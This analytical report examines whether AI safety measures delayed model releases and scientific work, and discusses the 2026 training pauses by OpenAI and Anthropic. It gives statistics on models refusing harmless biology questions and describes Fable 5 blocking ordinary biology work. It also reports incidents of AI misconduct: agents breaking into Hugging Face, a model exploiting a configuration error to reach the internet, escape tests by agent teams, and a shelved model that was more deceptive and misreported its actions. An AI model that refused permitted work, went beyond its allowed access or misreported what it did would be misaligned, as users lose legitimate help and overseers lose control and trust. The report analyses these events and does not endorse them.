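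They also complained that OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could fine-tune its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had checked only older and weaker ones. They objected, too, that it tested "checkpoints", versions of a model from before training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the company then releases a version that nobody has tested.

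OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that testers have no agreed standard for how much fine-tuning to do.

Automation plausibly explains part of the change. A computer can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight, and much of what testers learned from GPT-4 would have carried over to later models. The comparison also somewhat overstates the time spent on testing in 2023, since GPT-4's six months included work on the product. But automated tests mainly find problems someone has already thought of. Outside experts need time to discover new ones, and a model like o3 could do more harm than GPT-4 if they missed something.

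If the report is right, testing could no longer have been delaying OpenAI's releases by much. Cutting testing time also makes release dates a misleading guide to the pace of development. If the lab that trains a model every 12 months and tests it for six cuts testing to one week starting with its third model, it releases the second model in month 30 and the third just after month 36. The gap between releases falls from 12 months to a little over six, then returns to 12. Outsiders might conclude from the shorter gap that AI progress has nearly doubled in speed, even though the lab is training models at the same rate as before.

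In 2025, no binding global rule specified how long companies had to test a model. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, which began to apply that August, require companies to evaluate their most powerful models but set no minimum testing time.

It is hard to tell from outside how long companies test their models before release in 2026. The models that Anthropic released on 9 November may have been among the three that METR studied, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. If so, the company had between about a week and about four months to test them after training. The 48 days since its previous release don't narrow this range, because a company can test several models at once. With about four in testing at any time, Anthropic could spend six months on each and still release one every 48 days.

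## Whether scientific tools were held back

People who feared that caution about AI would lead to deaths were mostly thinking of science and medicine, so chatbot release dates are only indirect evidence about their claim. Google DeepMind published four major scientific AI systems between September and December 2023, and there is hardly any sign that safety concerns delayed them. Better examples of caution hindering science are a language model that Meta took offline in 2022 and the limits that Anthropic put on biology questions in 2026.

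### Specialised systems and frontier models

A specialised scientific system learns one kind of task from one kind of data. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence but can't answer a question about history. A frontier language model learns from a huge range of text and can attempt almost any task people can describe in words.

Specialised systems also tend to be far smaller. DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. Even if those chips had run at full speed throughout, they would have done about 2 × 10²² calculations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it did not apply to GraphCast.

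The letter's organisers did worry about some specialised systems. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ cited a 2022 demonstration by researchers that a model for designing medicines could propose chemical weapons. But the institute didn't ask anyone to stop building such models. A pause on giant training runs might even have freed some of DeepMind's chips and engineers for scientific work.

The institute also argued that a pause can help science. Its example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) agreed on rules for doing them safely. The institute said this led to "huge progress in biotechnology". That claim is too strong, because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without the halt, but the halt clearly didn't ruin the field.

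### The scientific systems of 2023

**AlphaMissense** came out in the journal Science on 19 September. A missense variant is a one-letter change in a gene that swaps one building block of a protein for another. Most are harmless, but some cause disease, and doctors often can't tell which. DeepMind adapted AlphaFold to score all 71 million possible missense variants in humans and classified 89% of them as probably harmless or probably harmful, compared with about 0.1% classified by human experts.

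Of the four systems, this is the only one whose release was visibly affected by safety concerns. DeepMind published the scores and the code but withheld the trained model to prevent unsafe uses. This restricted access, but it probably did little to hinder medicine, since geneticists could already look up the score for every single-letter change in a human protein. It was a greater obstacle for anyone who wanted to study other species or several changes at once.

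GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast, all in less than a minute on one chip. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Science published the paper on 14 November, almost 11 months after DeepMind posted a first version online. Peer review and revision can easily take that long, and other researchers could read about the method in the meantime.

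**GNoME** searches for new crystals, which engineers might use in batteries or computer chips. It proposes structures and predicts which are stable. Physics calculations then test the best candidates, and the results provide more training data. DeepMind announced on 29 November that it had found 2.2 million new structures and released the 380,000 most stable.

Chemists soon questioned how much of this was a discovery. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the released structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too rare to be practical. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, whose paper appeared alongside GNoME's, had reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Another group reanalysed its data and concluded that it hadn't made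 any new ones. If the critics are right, a delay to GNoME would have set materials science back less than the headlines suggested.

**FunSearch**, which DeepMind published on 14 December, is the only one of the four that used a general language model. The model writes short programs, an automatic checker runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million attempts, FunSearch beat a record in the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions it found 512 points, up from 496.

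Even FunSearch didn't need a frontier model. It ran on a version of PaLM 2 for writing code, which Google had trained with less compute than GPT-4, and the team found that the exact choice of model made little difference. DeepMind could have done all four projects while complying with the pause letter.

A review of published systems would miss any tool that DeepMind finished and never announced. It can also be hard to tell why a company holds something back. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but withheld the code for six months, and more than a thousand scientists complained. The company had consulted biosecurity experts, but a DeepMind executive attributed the restriction largely to the commercial interests of a sister company that designs drugs.

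### Galactica's three days

Meta built Galactica to help scientists cope with more papers than anyone can read. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes training the model on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The largest version scored 20.4% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. It also set records on two sets of medical questions.

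Meta put a demo online in mid-November 2022. LeCun promised that people could type in some text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a Technology Review article excerpted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

Scientists who tried Galactica, Meta's AI model for science, were alarmed. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that Michael Black, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, found that every answer he got was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". Galactica also attributed nonexistent papers to real scientists. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* describes academics asking the model about their own fields and getting the right buzzwords with the wrong details. It concludes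 that an explanation is useless if only an expert can check it.

Another complaint was that the demo blocked too much. A computer scientist told his followers that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, which Vice attributed to automated filters. Blocking searches about AIDS in a scientific tool is an extreme example of a safeguard obstructing medicine, but it affected few people because Meta took the demo down on 17 November. LeCun protested that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

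Researchers could still use Galactica after Meta took down its website. Meta said so at the time, and in September 2024 *SciDFM* (2024), a paper on another language model for science, still included Galactica as a point of comparison. A year after the launch, Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, said she still got a lot of requests for the model (VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023)). The requests suggest some demand, and that some people who wanted the model didn't know how to get it.

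Whether the website was a working tool is more doubtful. Taylor and colleagues tested the largest version on three sets of citations. It named the right paper 69.1% of the time for scientific concepts outside machine learning, 51.9% for machine-learning concepts, and 36.6% when it had to fill in a reference missing from a real paper. These were impressive results, since the best search-based method they tried got only 8.2% on the last test. (The test is harsh, because a different reference might have done just as well.) But suppose someone asks for a paper with ten references, and each is right with a probability of 69.1%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

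0.691¹⁰ ≈ 0.025

or about one in 40. LeCun had promised a finished paper, and Galactica was much closer to a source of suggestions.

LeCun's defenders could reply that ChatGPT also made things up, yet hundreds of millions of people have found it useful. Pineau claimed that Galactica made things up less than other models of the time, and that the problem was the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver. This is a reasonable point. If the demo had stayed up, scientists would probably have learned what to trust it with, as they later did with chatbots. But they didn't have to wait long to start learning this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta took the demo down.

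The team also lost a chance to learn what scientists would ask. In a reflection that Willison (2023) reproduced, Galactica's lead author explained that this was part of the demo's purpose and would have helped the team train a better version. He also admitted that his team of eight was overstretched and had released, "without checks", a demo of a base model (one that hadn't yet had that further training).

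When Meta released its next model, LLaMA, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it, which LeCun blamed on the "vitriol" over Galactica. The restriction didn't last, because someone leaked LLaMA a week later.

Galactica is the best example for the claim, but not a very good one, because it was withdrawn in 2022 and its critics were worried about fake science rather than extinction or biological weapons. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, attribute the withdrawal to the model's fabrications and poor performance. Even Andrew Ng, who campaigned against the pause five months later, would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo came out, though he praised the research and asked people to be kinder to the researchers in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*.

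### When models refuse biologists

Biology has the clearest examples of safeguards that hinder researchers. The same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, so AI companies try to stop their models from helping with dangerous work, and they sometimes block harmless work too.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, has measured how often this happens. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 questions. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144. The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and the main exceptions were Anthropic's.

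| Model | When tested | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 52 models | By July 2026 | Over 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By July 2026 | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By July 2026 | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October 2026 | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November 2026 | 56.7% |

The last two rows come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). In late October, Opus 5.5 was refusing more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Other companies' models remained much more permissive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models, and each answered at least 97.2% of questions.

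These percentages overstate the problem for a typical biologist, because SecureBio chose many of the harmless questions to be borderline. Ten of the harmless questions' 24 themes are subjects such as virology and biosafety, where Marshall and colleagues found that the wrongly refused questions clustered. The percentages understate the problem for a professional virologist, because a refusal counts as correct even if the person asking has a good reason. Of the 398 questions that a model should refuse, 149 are about research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss.

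Models seem to refuse some harmless questions unnecessarily. In the week when Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless questions, it kept refusing about 99% of the risky ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky questions to refusing 73.5%, while refusing hardly any more harmless ones. So at least some refusals of harmless questions came from crude filters, which a company can fix without making its model much more dangerous.

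For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the scientists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like plant extract breaks open human cells, a step that helps laboratories detect microbes in patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four models that anyone can download. Quick, an expert on the subject, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and those of the two best downloadable models at 85%. One of those two answers took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

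This was a single question, and the person who wrote it also marked the answers. But it shows how to judge the setback from a refusal, which is to compare the model that refused with the best one that didn't. Here the difference was a few minutes and some irritation. Constantinides and Quick were more bothered by the unpredictability. An earlier version of Opus had refused to explain basic terms in genetics in the same week that it discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. When a model refuses in the middle of a long automated task, the user has to find another one to finish it.

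Scientists lose more when the restricted model is much better than the alternatives. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter detected one, a weaker model, Opus 5, answered instead. On 1 July the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable 5 wouldn't give him the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and other users couldn't get it to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly (NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026)).

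Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) said that an update had cut these diversions by about 85%, but conceded that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argued that if it hadn't released the model with these restrictions, it would have had to keep it from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filters. I find this fairly convincing, because restricting access in one field is better for everyone else than delaying the release, and biologists still had Opus 5. But biologists had to wait the longest, even though Anthropic sees the greatest opportunity for AI to do good in their field.

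Trusted-access programmes are meant to solve this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model that the company offers under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only people in the company's trusted-access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company also has a verification scheme for life scientists who use its other models. These schemes could remove most of the burden for a researcher at a large university or drug company, but they will probably do less for a student or someone at a small laboratory abroad. Nobody seems to have published figures on how long applicants wait or how many get in.

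Some developers of specialised biology models have gone further and left risky data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 (2025) without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As intended, the model predicts those viruses poorly, so it is of little use to someone working on a flu vaccine. But the loss is narrow, and researchers at Arc and Stanford have used earlier and newer versions of Evo to design whole genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. In the laboratory, 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

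All the measured refusals date from 2026. They make it plausible that safeguards also hindered scientists in 2023, since GPT-4 refused some requests too, but the models were less useful for research then, so scientists had much less to lose from a refusal.

### Laboratories, data and drug approval

Safety measures are one of several things that can delay a discovery, and usually not the one that delays it most. For example, if the Berkeley laboratory really could make 41 new compounds every 17 days, it would need about 430 years to make all 380,000 of GNoME's candidates. Chemists would start with the most promising ones and use more than one laboratory. But with so many candidates to make, getting the list six months later would hardly have changed when anyone made a useful material from it.

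Weather forecasting is at the other extreme, because a better forecast is useful the same day. But forecasters also need time to trust a new method. The European weather centre whose forecasts GraphCast beat didn't put its own AI model into regular operation until February 2025, more than two years after the first GraphCast paper.

Collecting data can take even longer. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about 50 years, and GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records. In fields without such data, someone has to do the experiments first, however good the AI is.

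For medicines, the longest wait comes after the discovery. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Shortening that by a tenth would bring a drug forward by about nine months, which is longer than the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before its release. Amodei suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. He also expects AI to produce drugs with larger effects, which can be tested in smaller trials even without reform. He runs a company that restricts biology research, so he has an interest in blaming regulators for delays, but the length of drug trials is not in dispute.

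If slower AI progress delays a drug's discovery, patients still get the drug later, unless other candidates are already waiting for laboratories or trials. Amodei expects AI to create such a backlog and warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the approval system. If he is right, then past a certain point, speeding up AI would help patients less than fixing the system that tests its results.

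### General models begin to do the research

Scientific discoveries that depended on a frontier language model were hard to name in 2023 but easy to name by late 2026, at least in mathematics and computer science. That October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day over an error. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

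The same month, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found a surprisingly fast method for 3-SAT, a logic problem that many computer scientists had assumed would always take exponential time. No human contributed to the core idea. Claude is a general model, from the same family that people use to write emails and code, whereas FunSearch had needed a purpose-built checker and about a million attempts to improve one record.

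Protein design is a more mixed case. OpenAI announced in November that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to a Nature report summarised by UA.News, about 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so a delay to either kind of model could have held up the result. A protein that attaches to its target would still need much more development to become a medicine.

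These results strengthen Ng's 2023 argument that a better general model improves everything people build on it. If safety concerns had delayed every generation of models by three months, the October results would have arrived around January 2027. A three-month delay to a proof is a modest loss, though a larger one if other researchers are waiting to build on the proof.

A development slowdown would postpone such results, but a release delay might not. OpenAI and Anthropic got some of their best results from models that the public couldn't use, including the kind that labs withheld in 2026. A late release hurts scientists outside the labs, because they can't choose which problems the model works on. A mathematician whose problem is on OpenAI's list may get an answer months before the release, while a biologist with an equally good question has to wait.

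## The training pauses of 2026 as a comparison

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for safety reasons, which no leading lab did in 2023. Anthropic later postponed training its next model. Both companies called this "pacing", meaning they would limit how fast their models improve without stopping altogether. These are the best examples so far of labs deliberately slowing their own development. But the pauses were short and covered only some of the work, and outsiders know about them mostly from the companies' statements.

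### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might pose what its safety policy calls a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused partly because the policy already committed it to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

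OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and engineers adjust it so that it succeeds more often. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave well.

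Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped its researchers from running frontier models with code execution or internet access. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and safety research had priority.

The 2026 pauses were much closer to a development slowdown than anything OpenAI reported in 2023. The six-month wait before GPT-4's release delayed a model that had already been through its main training, whereas the 2026 pauses stopped OpenAI from improving its next models. They didn't stop all development, and OpenAI didn't mention halting pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

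In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business site Yicai, Liu (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. To outsiders, a development slowdown should first appear as a delay in later releases, since the models due next are already well advanced.

OpenAI's new monitoring may delay it more than the pause did. Automated systems now check what models do during training and testing, and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If that activity makes up half of the computing needed to develop a model, monitoring adds 10% to the total, and a lab with a fixed supply of chips would need 13.2 months for a model that would otherwise have taken 12.

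That is a delay of about five weeks, and unlike the pause, it recurs with every model. The true figure could be much lower, since the one-half is only an assumption and OpenAI may find more efficient ways to monitor. Even so, this estimate has a firmer basis than the guess of 12 days per model for 2023, which relied on a headcount ratio. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, as Heath reported in TIME (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

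A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total.

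During part of the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded in several ways. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies rely on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers released a fixed version and published a record of the flaw, so the pause had at least one benefit that outsiders could check.

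It is less clear what happened to OpenAI's largest run. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that it was still on hold in mid-September. OpenAI's statement about resuming on 1 October refers to its frontier models in general, so this run may or may not have been among them.

### The Astra model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

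Tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse on two safety evaluations and fell short on staying within the limits of its task. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, which summarises the original Wall Street Journal report, calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

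In 2023 Google launched Bard as a limited experiment even though its reviewers had judged that it wasn't ready. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a nearly ready product after a failed test, the day before a developer conference. These two decisions don't prove that the industry became more careful, but decisions like OpenAI's are hard to find in 2023.

The cancellation was probably a small setback for users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so users waited about a month longer than planned for a new version. If GPT-6.2 would have come out in November anyway, canceling GPT-6.1 eliminated one release without delaying later ones.

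### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic began by withholding Mythos, its most capable model at cyberattacks, from general release between February and June. In April it told the public that the model was too dangerous for them. The version it released in June was safer, and an Anthropic executive called the company's approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

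According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that the wait had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The lead was mainly commercial, since the wait, like the one for the first Claude, needn't have slowed the next model.

In August, Anthropic didn't think it needed a pause like OpenAI's, saying that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 12 September, Amodei had become convinced that the industry needed to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly by helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

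He made this case while accepting most of the argument about opportunity cost. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he also thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. He and Andreessen disagree much more about the size of the danger and what delay can achieve than about the value of medicine.

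Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that, according to the essay, the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Slowing down depended on agreements with other labs and, later, with authoritarian governments.

That criticism was fair in September, but Anthropic later slowed one project without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

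The delay was still in force as of early December. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, says Anthropic had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches says the hold covers only some newer models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would use up nearly half that lead. But six weeks is only about a tenth of the shorter of the two periods he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

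Anthropic's next model may be delayed by less than the full six weeks, because researchers can keep improving the current models through reinforcement learning and use the extra time to plan the new run better. On the other hand, the company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others. If the total is 150 people, that is less than 3% of the roughly 5,600 employees LinkedIn listed in July.

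Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use that model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. He wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Fourteen days doesn't slow things down very much. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. The delay from going without it for *w* days is

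*w* × 0.2 ÷ 1.2

or about 2.3 days for a 14-day wait and 15 days for a 90-day wait. A long wait has a larger effect if new models come quickly. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, roughly one a month. At that rate, with a 60-day wait, its researchers would always be using a model about two generations old.

### The pledge that Anthropic loosened

These actions came after Anthropic had weakened its main promise to pause training. In September 2023 it published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards hadn't kept up with them. This was the nearest thing to a binding pause that any leading lab offered in 2023, though it didn't stop any training that year. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy so that it no longer had to pause alone while rivals continued. It argued that if careful developers stopped and careless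 ones didn't, the world could end up less safe.

That reasoning has some merit, since one cautious lab may barely slow frontier development. But a lab could use it to justify almost any decision to keep going, since some rival will nearly always still be training.

Anthropic gave up an obligation in February, and its delay in the autumn was voluntary. A company can cancel a voluntary delay more easily than one it has promised. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. OpenAI's August pause is better evidence that written commitments matter, because its policy required a pause at a certain level of risk and the company did pause. However, OpenAI also decides when a model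 has reached that level.

### The employees' petition

In late July, before either company announced a slowdown in training, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies warned in a petition that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this kind of development. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not a call for one now.

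The petition's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter didn't work at the labs they wanted to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition. According to a count made soon after publication, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff LinkedIn listed for each company. The petition therefore had more support among leaders than these percentages suggest.

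So many senior people signed the petition partly because it didn't require them to stop anything. In this respect it resembles the 2023 extinction statement more than the pause letter. Nate Soares called the petition "softpedaling", partly because someone could read "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches and not the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right, because a blunter petition would have had fewer signatures.

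The petition's central claim is that competition makes it very hard for one company to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and wrote that no one was willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a lab can stop some work alone for a few weeks, but no lab has yet shown that it will do so for long enough to lose its competitive position.

### How Washington and Beijing responded

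The American and Chinese governments reacted more clearly to Amodei's September essay than to the petition, and both were hostile. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

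Beijing saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Washington of wanting to keep its monopoly on advanced AI. Amodei's essay gave China some reason for this suspicion, because he wanted American labs to slow down while the US tightened chip export controls, which would preserve or widen the American lead.

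A columnist discusses this tension in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, using a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. The model has four possible outcomes:

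- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

The columnist thinks Amodei was worried about the last outcome but proposed the wrong remedy. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more for a joint slowdown than export controls. Trump's remark suggests the second outcome, because a player who thinks only winning matters has little reason to pause.

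The model simplifies a lot, for example by treating each country as a single player when American labs race mainly against one another. It still helps explain why leading labs could favour pacing while both governments rejected it. A lab that falls six weeks behind another American lab loses customers, whereas a government that believes it is in a winner-takes-all race with a foreign power thinks it could lose much more.

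### Reasons to doubt the slowdown

Users had little reason to notice a slowdown because companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users soon after pausing its training. These releases don't show that the pauses were fake, because the models were already well advanced.

Rivals also didn't stop. Google's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Google's releases, like Anthropic's, are better evidence of training in the summer than of current training. Still, if neither Google nor Meta slowed down, the pauses delayed the frontier by less than they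 delayed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The more cynical objection is that the announcements were advertising, and Tech Trenches supports it with their dates. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering on 1 June, and an essay on AI that builds itself came out three days later. Amodei's first pacing essay appeared about ten weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November, and his second appeared 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches admits it has no proof that anyone planned this.

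The last date fits the theory rather badly, since an essay published after the offering couldn't have raised the offer price. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company wouldn't normally advertise a strength that way, although Anthropic had a legal duty to disclose risks.

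Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. They could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

OpenAI had different, financial reasons to want good publicity. According to Liu, its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some people online suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart. But the same financial pressure made a real pause more expensive for OpenAI, and the company later admitted that a new model was more deceptive than the old one, which was unlikely to impress customers.

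The companies reply that caution has set them back. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei wrote in the second part of his essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic had repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

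Neither company has said how much its training delay cost. The delays were probably costly, because both companies sell access to their best models and releasing a model late delays sales. But they likely cost less than the tone of the announcements suggests, since a pause of two weeks or even six can overlap with work that would have taken time anyway.

So the slowdown was probably real but small. A company can have a selfish reason to announce a pause and still have paused. The doubts about motive matter more for predicting what labs will do next, because a lab that slows down for its reputation will presumably speed up again once the publicity no longer outweighs the drawbacks.

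### The pauses beside 2023

The table compares the main cases. The last column covers only what outsiders could have checked at the time.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Who decided | What it cost | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Nothing | Signatories asked for at least six months | No lab agreed | Nothing | Nobody had a pause to verify |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Public release | About 6 to 11 months | Anthropic | Perhaps billions of dollars, on Perrigo's estimate | Few people knew the model existed |
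| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Public release | About six months, partly for product work | OpenAI | No published figure | Outside testers saw early versions |
| Mythos, 2026 | General release | February to June | Anthropic | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Anyone could see that it wasn't on sale |
| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI, under its own policy | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Nobody outside, as far as the public knows |
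| OpenAI's largest run, 2026 | The run itself | At least four weeks | OpenAI | No published figure | Nobody outside, as far as the public knows |
| OpenAI's second pause, 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI | No published figure | Outsiders could check a software flaw it uncovered, but not the dates |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | For good, though GPT-6.2 came out in November | OpenAI | A launch planned for October | Anyone could see that it didn't come out |
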